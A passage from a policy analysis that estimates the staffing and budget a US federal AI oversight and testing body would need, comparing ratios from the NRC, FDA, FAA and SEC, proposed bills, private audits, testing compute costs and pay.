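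Even CAISI's whole budget overstates what the centre spends on overseeing American developers. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus, including spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. Using the whole budget as the numerator of a resource ratio therefore repeats, on a smaller scale, the mistake of counting air traffic control as aviation safety oversight.

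The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The Associated Press reported that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings, but others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

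In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. It has still published some material. NIST's website lists an item on a Chinese model released that month, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

### How the Institute for Progress reached $84 million

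IFP made a task-based estimate by listing the centre's duties and working out what each would cost. It took the duties from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary's announcement of the centre, then sorted them into four groups. Each technical post costs about $350,000, which is a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal pay scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's running costs. Dividing each group's cost by this amount gives almost exactly a whole number of posts.

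| Duty | Annual cost | Implied posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

IFP then added the other costs of running the centre:

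1. One support employee for every six to ten specialists brings the cost to between $57 million and $61 million.
2. A further 10 percent for overhead raises it to between $63 million and $67 million.
3. Contracts and grants add 10 percent of that amount, and computing adds 8 percent, for a total of $74 million to $79 million.

This is somewhat less than IFP's total of "up to $84 million", so the full model must include more support staff or other costs. Working backwards from $84 million with the same percentages gives about 184 employees, or $456,000 per person. That is more than the FDA's drug programme spends per FTE and less than the SEC spends, so it is not unusual for a federal regulator.

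IFP also priced a limited version of the centre at $26 million, which would pay for about 57 people on the same assumptions. They would run basic tests on new American and foreign models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would have little time to work with intelligence agencies or other countries, and none to write AI incidents into industry standards. The administration's 2027 request would fund roughly this version. But IFP points out that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

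The estimate is probably too low for testing. IFP assumes that the centre can build most of its tests early, use them for "many years" before major updates, and move staff to other work. Models now often reach top scores on a new benchmark within a year or two, so the 70 people developing tests may never be free for other work. The salaries are also far below what AI companies pay leading researchers, and IFP accepts that senior staff would need more than the normal federal maximum. The estimate allows less than $6 million a year for computing, which may be enough only if companies give the centre free access to their models.

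But some of the cost may be avoidable. The centre could develop biological and nuclear tests jointly with the departments that already have the experts. IFP has assigned few people to testing general abilities because companies already do this well. IFP also wants a larger centre and checked its staffing assumptions partly against the British institute, so the similarity between the two budgets is weak evidence that either is right.

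IFP gets a much higher number, $850 million a year, by calculating what the US would spend if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing AI as the UK does. That looks too high, because the UK institute's £66 million is about 0.005 percent of UK public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion, and the same share of $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending. Either way, the comparison only shows what another government has chosen to spend.

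### What the estimate leaves out

IFP's list doesn't include writing binding rules, investigating companies, imposing fines, defending the centre in court, licensing auditors or following up mandatory incident reports, since the AI Action Plan gives the centre none of these jobs. The $84 million is therefore the price of a well-equipped testing laboratory and can't be compared directly with the budget of the NRC or the SEC. The SEC, for example, spends more than half its budget on enforcement and examinations.

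Bullock gives an example of work that the model doesn't cover. California requires large developers to publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. xAI complies by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" version, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. A regulator that could set a minimum standard would need staff to write the standard, read each company's document and argue with the company's lawyers.

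At IFP's rates, every 50 people hired for such work would add about $23 million a year. The number needed depends mostly on what the law requires the regulator to do. A regulator that collects reports from six companies might manage with 50 people, but one that has to defend blocking a model worth billions of dollars could need many more.

### What bills in Congress would pay

Congress's proposed funding for the centre has changed more than the centre's proposed duties. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorize $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He conceded that it was "not possible right now to know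 exactly how much" the centre needed.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also describes a power to charge fees to large developers and auditors. The centre would become much more like a regulator, licensing auditors, receiving reports of critical safety incidents and helping administer a law with fines of up to $1 million a day.

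If the centre also did everything on IFP's list, it would spend $84 million of the $100 million on that work. The remaining $16 million would pay for about 35 people to do all the regulatory work, unless fees brought in more. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock expects this to include the New York, California and Illinois laws on frontier AI, so the federal centre would also have to take over the work done under those laws.

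Three later proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in what else they would require:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the government this blocking power without setting binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
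- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three seems to have a widely reported cost estimate, but each would need more than a testing laboratory. The MONITOR Act would probably add the most routine work, because the regulator would have to rule on every advanced model, including the safe ones. The SAFE AI Act would leave some time to recruit, since most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

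### Government evaluators inside AI companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also calls for evaluators inside AI companies. His proposed law would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

The main argument for working on site is that a model can be dangerous before its release. A company may use a new model internally for months, including to help build the next one, and an outside tester sees only what the company submits. Someone on site could follow training as it happened, read internal test results and notice if managers ignored them.

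Neither proposal has a well-known staffing figure, but staffing at older regulators suggests a wide range. Six companies have made AI safety commitments to the White House. Placing two evaluators at each, the minimum number of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, would take 12 people and cost about $5.5 million a year at IFP's full cost per employee. Placing 110 at each, as many as the bank regulators stationed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, would take 660 people and cost about $300 million a year. The first programme would cost less than CAISI's present budget, and the second more than three times IFP's estimate for the whole centre.

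If the law placed evaluators at an AI company but gave them no right to see training records or query unreleased models, they would depend on what its managers chose to show them, as JPMorgan's examiners did. Besides this access, they would need specialists at headquarters to interpret what they found and a manager with the power to act on it. Two people per company could be useful, but they would achieve very little without that support.

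### Private audits and who checks the auditors

Some oversight costs will not appear in a regulator's budget, because governments are requiring or encouraging AI companies to hire private auditors. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In Illinois, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few such standards, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient with their customers. The main deterrent to hiring a lenient auditor would be the risk of losing a lawsuit after something went wrong.

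The Great American AI Act would keep the private auditors and add government supervision. CAISSI would license these "independent verification organizations", set their conflict-of-interest rules and minimum audit standards, and revoke the licences of any that fell short. Developers would have to give the auditors enough access to company materials, and the auditors would report to CAISSI. The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so the risk of losing their licence would be the strongest check on careless work, provided CAISSI had enough staff to spot a bad audit.

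Bullock also found a gap in the enforcement powers. CAISSI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but it isn't clear that the developer would have to fix the problems the auditor found. Trahan's office has indicated it may be willing to change this.

The federal government has meanwhile begun a voluntary version. The White House said in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so companies will choose auditors before they know the standards. When President Trump announced the underlying agreement in September, he asked for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not said how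 it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

Audits could cost more than CAISSI does. If an audit takes ten people six months, and each person costs $500,000 a year, it would cost $2.5 million. Auditing six companies would cost $15 million, as much as CAISSI's 2026 funding including the loan. A resource ratio based only on government spending would exclude these costs, just as it excludes the wages Boeing pays to the employees who check its aircraft for the FAA.

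Private audits don't remove the need for public oversight either. US public companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, and Congress created the PCAOB after the Enron scandal to inspect those auditors. The PCAOB oversees the audits of thousands of companies, so an AI equivalent could be far smaller, but neither Illinois nor the White House has yet said who would inspect AI auditors.

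## What would each older ratio imply for AI oversight?

Applying the older regulators' ratios to AI gives oversight budgets of about $32 million to $2 billion a year. Most of that spread comes from the choice of denominator. The NRC's figures alone give $36 million if each AI developer counts as one reactor, and $2 billion if AI oversight gets the same share of industry revenue as nuclear oversight. One result, $850 million, is a published estimate from the Institute for Progress. The others are new calculations based on published figures and some assumptions.

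### How big is the AI industry?

Anthropic has published the most useful figures because it had to file accounts before selling shares. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later. The amended version gives revenue of $16.956 billion for July to September 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's revenue for the same three months. At that pace, the two companies' combined revenue would be about $108 billion a year.

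| Measure | Figure | Date or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI | $108 billion a year | July–September 2026, times four |
| Staff, Anthropic | about 5,300 | 30 September 2026 |
| Staff, six developers | about 32,000 | Assumes each is the size of Anthropic |
| Research spending, Anthropic | not reported; roughly $24 billion a year at most | First half of 2026, doubled |
| Data-centre investment | roughly $650 billion | Plans of four large companies for 2026 |
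| Large developers covered by state laws | 6 | Assumption, late 2026 |
| Major model releases | 12 to 36 a year | Assumption, late 2026 |

The revenue figure leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceX, which don't report their revenue from frontier models separately. Adding the cloud companies' AI sales could count some sales twice, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

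The staff figure for Anthropic comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Extending it to six companies gives a crude estimate. Counting everyone at Google and Meta would give a far larger number, but most of those people sell advertising, run data centres or work on products that have little to do with frontier models.

The count of six developers is also only a working number. California and New York place their heaviest duties on companies that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Six companies signed up to the White House's safety commitments, but they include Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and leave out Amazon and Microsoft, which train large models of their own. The EU's strictest rules probably cover more companies, because their computing-power threshold is a tenth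 of California's.

The number of releases depends on what counts as a new model. If each company releases one every two months, as David Sacks has remarked, six developers would release 36 a year. Many of these are cheaper or slightly improved versions of an existing model. If each company releases two substantially new models a year, the total is 12.

### A share of revenue

The NRC spends about $19 on reactor oversight for every $1,000 that nuclear plants earn. The same share of $108 billion is $2.05 billion a year. The FAA's ratio gives $486 million, the FDA's $475 million and the SEC's $281 million. The Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISI, the federal testing centre since renamed CAISSI, works out at about $456,000 per employee. At that rate, $2.05 billion would pay for 4,500 officials, nearly as many people as Anthropic employs.

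These results would have been much smaller a year earlier. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and Anthropic's filing implies about $4 billion for the same year. Applying the FDA's ratio to that combined $17 billion gives $75 million. A regulator funded this way would have had to grow sixfold in about a year while overseeing roughly the same companies.

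Price cuts would shrink a regulator's budget if it were tied to industry revenue. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Over a full year, at the FDA's ratio, that would remove $10.6 million from the regulator's budget, slightly more than CAISI's 2026 appropriation. Yet cheaper models could easily give the regulator more work, since more people would use them.

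Revenue forecasts don't solve the problem. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A legislature that had relied on those projections would have set the budget too high by its own formula.

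Revenue is also a poor guide to which customers are dangerous. Fried reports that Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think many of them were querying its models in bulk to train competing ones. A regulator would probably want to spend much more time on that revenue than on the rest.

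Research spending might be a better denominator, because the FDA and the FAA's certification service mostly assess new products. The FDA costs about $18 for every $1,000 its industry spends on research, and the FAA's certification service costs about $15. But the figures reported from Anthropic's filing don't separate research from the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.152 billion on personnel, which together come to $24.2 billion at an annual rate. If all of that were research, the FDA's ratio would imply an oversight budget of $435 million for Anthropic alone. If half were, the budget would be $218 million.

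Even this measure depends partly on licensees' share prices, and a rise in those doesn't add to a regulator's workload. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion from the first half of 2025, while cash pay rose by $510 million.

### Regulators per employee

The older regulators have between 3.5 and 18 staff for every 1,000 people in their industries. Developers with 32,000 staff would have about 110 officials overseeing them at the SEC's ratio, 240 at the FAA's, 480 at the FDA's and 570 at the NRC's. At $456,000 each, these officials would cost between $51 million and $260 million a year.

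These budgets are much lower than the ones based on revenue because AI companies earn so much per employee. Anthropic's revenue per employee was more than $6.6 million over the twelve months to September, and its latest quarter implies nearly $13 million a year. The figure is about $500,000 for nuclear plants and about $670,000 for securities firms. For Anthropic alone, the NRC's ratio to industry revenue implies a budget of $1.3 billion, but its ratio to industry staff implies only 95 officials, costing $44 million.

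The staff count is steadier than revenue, though Anthropic still grew from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. A more serious weakness is that a company can use its own models for work that would otherwise need more people. If it doubled its research output without hiring anyone, this ratio would add no officials.

### Inspectors per company

The NRC budgets for thirteen mission-direct staff per reactor. Thirteen for each of six AI developers would be 78 people. They would cost $36 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate, or $43 million at the NRC's $7.2 million per reactor. JPMorgan Chase had 110 examiners assigned to it in 2012. The same number for each developer would be 660 people, costing about $300 million a year at the Institute's rate.

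Treating a developer as one reactor implies relatively light oversight, because a reactor is a single machine at a fixed site and one company can run many. Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator, runs about 20. If a developer is more like Constellation, the NRC's ratio gives 260 people for each developer and 1,560 in total, at a cost of more than $700 million.

JPMorgan, like Anthropic, is a company, but it had about 260,000 employees in 2012, nearly fifty times as many as Anthropic has now. Regulators had 110 examiners there, or one for every 2,400 employees, and at that ratio Anthropic would have two. Anyone who wants 110 evaluators at each AI company therefore has to argue that what the company builds is as important as a giant bank, since its number of employees doesn't justify that many.

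### Hours per model

FDA staff spend an average of 7,849 hours reviewing a drug with a new active ingredient or a new biological product. At the NRC's full rate of $337 an hour, a review of that length would cost $2.6 million. Twelve such reviews a year would cost $32 million and take 64 people, each working 1,481 hours on reviews. Thirty-six would cost $95 million and take 191 people.

It would make more sense to review minor releases less thoroughly, as the FDA does with new-drug applications that don't involve a new active ingredient. It spends an average of 2,922 hours on each of those. Twelve long reviews and 24 shorter ones would take 164,000 hours, require 111 people and cost $55 million.

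The NRC's fee cap for a new reactor without earlier approvals implies up to 85,000 hours of work per review. At that length, 12 reviews would cost $344 million and 36 would cost $1.03 billion. This benchmark is a poor match for AI because an initial reactor licence lasts up to 40 years, so the effort is spread over decades of operation, while a developer may replace its best model within months.

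Speed also matters more for AI. A regulator would need about 32 people on a single model to finish 7,849 hours of work within two months. The FDA's hours cover reading and questioning evidence that the drug company has already produced. A government tester that designs and runs its own experiments has more work to do and must also pay for computing power.

The Institute for Progress's plan allows far less time for each AI release than the FDA spends on a drug review. It implies 39 posts for monitoring AI progress and running tests. If those staff worked only on 36 releases a year, they would have about 1,600 hours for each, a fifth of what the FDA spends on a new active ingredient. They would also have to follow foreign models and help the intelligence agencies, so the actual hours would be fewer.

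AI companies could start releasing major models more often. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If faster progress doubled the number of major models, a budget based on review hours would double too, unless AI also made the reviews quicker.

### Britain's share of public spending

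The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it spent the same share of its government budget on this as the UK does. The figure falls to about $350 million if the budgets compared are total UK public spending and total US federal spending.

The difference may arise because the calculation used a narrow measure of government spending for the UK and a broad one for the US. The $850 million is 0.012 percent of $7 trillion in US federal spending. The UK AI Security Institute's £66 million for 2025/26 is 0.012 percent of about £540 billion, which is close to the day-to-day spending of British government departments. That measure excludes state pensions, most benefits and debt interest, while the $7 trillion includes the American equivalents.

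The higher figure is less extreme relative to the size of the economy. £66 million is about 0.0022 percent of the UK's GDP of roughly £3 trillion, and the same share of a $31 trillion American economy is about $680 million.

But there is little reason for a testing budget to grow with the size of the country. The British and American institutes test many of the same models, and a model doesn't need eight times as many tests in a country whose economy is eight times as large. If the United States matched the British budget of £60 million for 2026/27, it would spend about $80 million. This is close to the Institute for Progress's figure of $84 million, which was based partly on the British institute's staffing.

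### Why do the answers differ so much?

In the table, the staff figures for the revenue and public-spending rows are each row's cost divided by $456,000. Only the $850 million figure comes from a published estimate.

| Calculation | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue, SEC to NRC | 620–4,500 | $281 million–$2.05 billion |
| Regulators per industry employee, SEC to NRC | 110–570 | $51–260 million |
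| Staff per reactor, six developers | 78 | $36 million |
| Examiners at JPMorgan, six developers | 660 | $300 million |
| FDA review hours, 12 to 36 releases | 64–191 | $32–95 million |
| NRC review hours, 12 to 36 releases | 690–2,070 | $344 million–$1.03 billion |
| UK share of public spending, as published | 1,860 | $850 million |
| UK share of public spending, recalculated | 770 | $350 million |

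The highest cost is 64 times the lowest, and the choice of regulator accounts for a fairly small part of that gap. With revenue as the denominator, the NRC's ratio gives a cost about seven times that of the SEC's. Changing the denominator of the NRC's ratio from reactors to revenue raises the cost 57-fold.

The NRC's ratios imply such different budgets for frontier AI because a few companies with fairly small staffs earn more than $100 billion a year. The ratios would imply similar budgets for an industry whose revenue, employees and sites were in roughly the same proportions as in nuclear power. An AI company earns as much as dozens of reactors but would count as one site, so no single ratio can reproduce the NRC's level of oversight for AI.

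### What if data-centre investment replaces revenue?

AI companies and their suppliers are spending much more on computing than developers earn from selling models. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft said early in 2026 that they planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres. Using this planned investment instead of revenue as the denominator multiplies every revenue-based result by six.

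| Regulator's ratio | Applied to $108 billion of revenue | Applied to $650 billion of investment |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, $19 per $1,000 | $2.05 billion | $12.4 billion |
| FAA, $4.50 | $486 million | $2.9 billion |
| FDA, $4.40 | $475 million | $2.9 billion |
| SEC, $2.60 | $281 million | $1.7 billion |

The right-hand column applies a share of older industries' revenue to AI's investment. Using investment for both makes the answer worse. The owners of US reactors spend roughly $5 billion a year on capital works, so the NRC's budget for operating reactors is about $136 per $1,000 of investment. The same share of $650 billion would be nearly $90 billion, more than ninety times the NRC's entire budget. That result reflects how few reactors the US has been building compared with data centres.

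Anthropic's own commitments are no easier to use. The company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. Applying the NRC's ratio to the whole sum gives $17 billion for oversight, but the commitments run for about 20 years. Spread evenly over that period, they come to $45 billion a year, which gives $850 million a year for oversight. Some of the spending may never happen. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, according to Fried, and either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's payments also help fund data centres built by other companies, so adding its commitments to theirs would count some data centres twice.

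Data-centre investment would be more relevant if a law limited how much computing power a company could use for training. Inspectors would then have to check what the machines were doing, and the number and size of the sites would affect their work. Even then, the number of sites or chips would be a better measure than dollars invested.

### Which ratios suit testing, and which suit inspection?

Review hours are the best basis for sizing a body that tests AI models. The workload depends on how many models the body reviews and how many hours staff spend on each, and a legislature can change either number and see how the cost changes. The main uncertainty is whether a thorough evaluation takes 1,600 hours, 8,000 or many more.

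Staff per company is more useful for inspection, which means checking a developer's security, reading its internal test results and following up incidents. This work continues even when a company releases nothing. Large banks are probably a better guide than reactors, because bank examiners have to follow business decisions and changing risks rather than one well-understood machine. But 110 people is probably far more than a company of 5,300 needs at first. Regulators per employee can be a rough check on an inspection budget but not on a testing budget, because a small company can release as many models as a large one.

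Shares of revenue, data-centre investment and public spending don't measure either job, but revenue can show whether a budget is unusually low. CAISI's appropriation of up to $10 million is about nine cents for every $1,000 of Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue, and $84 million would be 78 cents. Both are well below the SEC's $2.60, the lowest ratio among the four older regulators.

Every result in the main table is also at least twice CAISI's 2026 funding of about $15 million. The $84 million estimate falls within the range calculated from FDA review hours, so it is plausible for a testing laboratory, but it would not cover inspection as well. Conducting 12 long and 24 short reviews and assigning 13 inspectors to each of six developers would cost about $91 million. With inspection teams as large as JPMorgan's, the total would be about $356 million. The $91 million figure counts some work twice,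 because some of the NRC's 13 staff per reactor review applications. But neither total includes writing rules, bringing enforcement cases or developing new tests, and test development is the largest item in the Institute for Progress's estimate.

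## Where do the comparisons with older industries mislead?

Most of the differences between AI and the four older industries make a ratio-based budget too low. Testing can use a lot of computing power, experts cost several times a normal federal salary, and much of what a regulator would want to check never goes through a review before sale. Two differences can reduce the budget needed. A few very large companies may be cheaper to oversee, per dollar of revenue, than many small ones, and AI tools may let a regulator do more with fewer people.

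### A handful of developers

The SEC has enough staff to examine only about one investment adviser in eleven each year. A regulator of six AI developers could hardly examine only one of them a year. To examine all six annually, it would need about eleven times as many examiners per company as the SEC has per adviser.

Company size works in the other direction, because the oversight a company needs may grow more slowly than the company. In the Federal Reserve's data, a bank 10 percent larger needed only about 6 percent more supervision for the same effect. Anthropic and OpenAI average $54 billion a year in revenue, about 146 times as much as a reactor. If the banking result held over so wide a range, each company would need about 20 times as much oversight as a reactor (146^0.6 ≈ 20), which would cost $143 million a year, or $286 million for both. Applying the NRC's share of reactor revenue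 to the two companies gives $2.05 billion, about seven times that estimate. Counting each company as one reactor gives about a twentieth of it.

The sevenfold figure is only a rough guide because it extrapolates a long way from a finding about banks. The Federal Reserve also sets its supervisory hours roughly in proportion to a bank's size, which is an argument for the revenue ratio. Oversight in proportion to revenue is easier to justify if a failure at a leading AI developer would be worse than several failures at small ones.

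### Computing power for tests

Many AI tests stop a model once it has used a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that low limits hide much of what new models can do.

AISI gave models hacking tasks and estimated the longest task each could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens. A regulator that tested with a low token limit could therefore approve a model without discovering how much more a well-funded attacker could do with it.

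AISI found that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, where models must rebuild existing software from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens.

The table shows how this could affect a budget, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens and 500 attempts per model, such as five attempts at each of 100 tasks.

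| Token limit | Cost per attempt | Cost per model | Cost for 12 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $12.50 | $6,250 | $75,000 |
| 50 million | $250 | $125,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 billion | $5,000 | $2.5 million | $30 million |

At the lowest limit, computing costs almost nothing. At the highest, it would nearly double the $32 million estimate for twelve models based on FDA review hours. It would also be about five times the amount included for computing in the Institute for Progress's $84 million estimate.

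The FDA doesn't pay for clinical trials, so a defender of the comparison could argue that developers should pay for AI tests. A law requiring them to run the tests, or to supply computing power for free, would remove most of this cost from the public budget. But the regulator would then have to check how the company set up each test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting results across a range of computing budgets and disclosing the test settings, which would make that check easier.

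The $30 million is also closer to a maximum than a typical bill. Only the hardest tasks need a billion tokens, and in a test of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI has pointed out that setting the limit too high wastes money on tokens that don't improve the estimate. It has released a tool that ends test runs once the result is precise enough, and is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

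### Pay and recruitment

An AI regulator would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests about $1 million a year as a pay benchmark for high-quality AI engineers. The standard federal pay scale in Washington has a 2026 maximum of $197,200, according to OPM, the federal personnel agency.

Paying staff $1 million a year each would add about $805,000 per person to the Institute's estimate, before any increase in overhead. For the 39 people it assigns to monitoring AI and running tests, that would add $31 million a year, raising the total from $84 million to $115 million. For all 148 posts in its list of duties, it would add $119 million, raising the total to $203 million. Budgets based on the older regulators' pay are too low by similar amounts if the new agency has to match industry pay.

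An AI regulator probably doesn't have to match industry pay for everyone. Its inspectors, lawyers and managers don't all need to be leading AI engineers, and some engineers will accept less money for public service. The UK's AI institute has more than 100 technical staff without paying Silicon Valley salaries to all of them. Congress has also let some regulators pay more than the standard scale, including the SEC, where pay and benefits average $343,000.

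Thomas doubts that Congress would approve a $1 million salary for a civil servant. It could, but Thomas argues that in practice it creates self-regulatory organizations when it wants expert staff and quick decisions. An industry-funded body modelled on FINRA could set its own salaries. Thomas's argument is persuasive about the highest salaries, but it doesn't show that a regulator needs many people at that level.

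Congress could make smaller reforms first. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames divestment rules and slow hiring as well as pay caps. Divestment rules can force officials to sell shares in companies their work affects, a serious obstacle for engineers who have received much of their pay in stock. The paper proposes a special hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts and a part-time reserve. A bill before Congress, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026, would also expand the power to hire critical technical experts.

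Higher pay won't help an agency recruit if it has no vacancies. The CAISI team that assesses frontier models was not hiring at the end of September 2026, according to NIST (2026).

Some staff would also need security clearances. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. An AI test could produce one, for example by showing how to use a model to attack a power grid, and an oversight body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies. Finance is therefore a poor guide to the cost of security. The NRC is a better one because it already handles secret information about protecting nuclear plants.

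### Capabilities that change within one budget cycle

US agencies usually start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. The AI models they will test that year don't exist yet and may be far more capable than current ones.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year and 32-fold in the 18 months before a budget takes effect.

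Testing costs would grow too. In AISI's data, a tenfold increase in task length raises the tokens needed by roughly five to ten times. If the tasks that models can complete became ten times longer in a year, a regulator that had spent $30 million on computing could need $150 million to $300 million the next year to test models at the limit of their abilities, unless prices fell or it found a cheaper method. The older regulators' ratios don't allow for costs that grow this fast, and neither does the UK's plan to give its institute a flat £60 million a year until 2029/30.

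These figures depend on a measure that researchers still dispute:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
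- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 2.3-fold error matters little for a budget, because at METR's rate it amounts to about four months of progress. Naam's 33-fold gap matters more. It amounts to about 18 months of progress even if real work follows the same trend, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly. If Naam is right, the budget could grow more gradually.

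A defender of fixed ratios can also argue that much of a regulator's work depends on the number of companies and models, and little on how capable the models are. Reading a developer's security plan takes about as long whether its model can work alone for two hours or twenty. This argument is good for inspection but weak for testing, which suggests using a steadier formula to fund inspectors and giving the testing budget a reserve or multi-year funding.

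### Tests that nobody has settled

When the FDA reviews a drug, its staff usually have results from trials that compared patients who took it with patients who didn't, on outcomes chosen in advance. The NRC has long required calculations showing that reactor fuel would stay below a set temperature if the plant lost coolant. People still argue about individual results, but the regulator and the company mostly agree on what a good test looks like.

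Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Reports often leave out the uncertainty in the results, a model can change after certification, and models soon reach top scores on new tests. When METR released an expanded set of tasks in January 2026, for example, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that the newest models already failed relatively few of them. By November, METR had added much longer tasks.

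Even a good test may not show how dangerous a model is. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, argues that scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. A rise from 60 to 70 percent might mean a trivial improvement or a major new danger. Engineers can measure how far a reactor's temperature is below its limit, but they have no comparable way to measure how close an AI model is to causing a catastrophe.

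A ratio based on the FDA's review hours is therefore too low for AI, because reviewers spend those hours applying methods that others have mostly developed. The Institute for Progress uses 70 development posts for every 39 that monitor AI and run tests. Adding development work in that proportion would raise the $32 million estimate for twelve reviews to about $89 million.

A fair reply is that older regulators didn't start with settled methods either. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked, but the FDA didn't define an adequate trial in its rules until 1970. The agency helped develop the science because it had to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a broader case for borrowing from older industries. It argues that cars, toys, aircraft and drugs all get independent checks, while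 AI safety claims still rely on tests that developers run themselves or commission from firms they choose. This is a good argument for copying older regulators' independence, but it doesn't show that their budgets are the right size for AI oversight.

### Why more staff may not buy a reliable verdict

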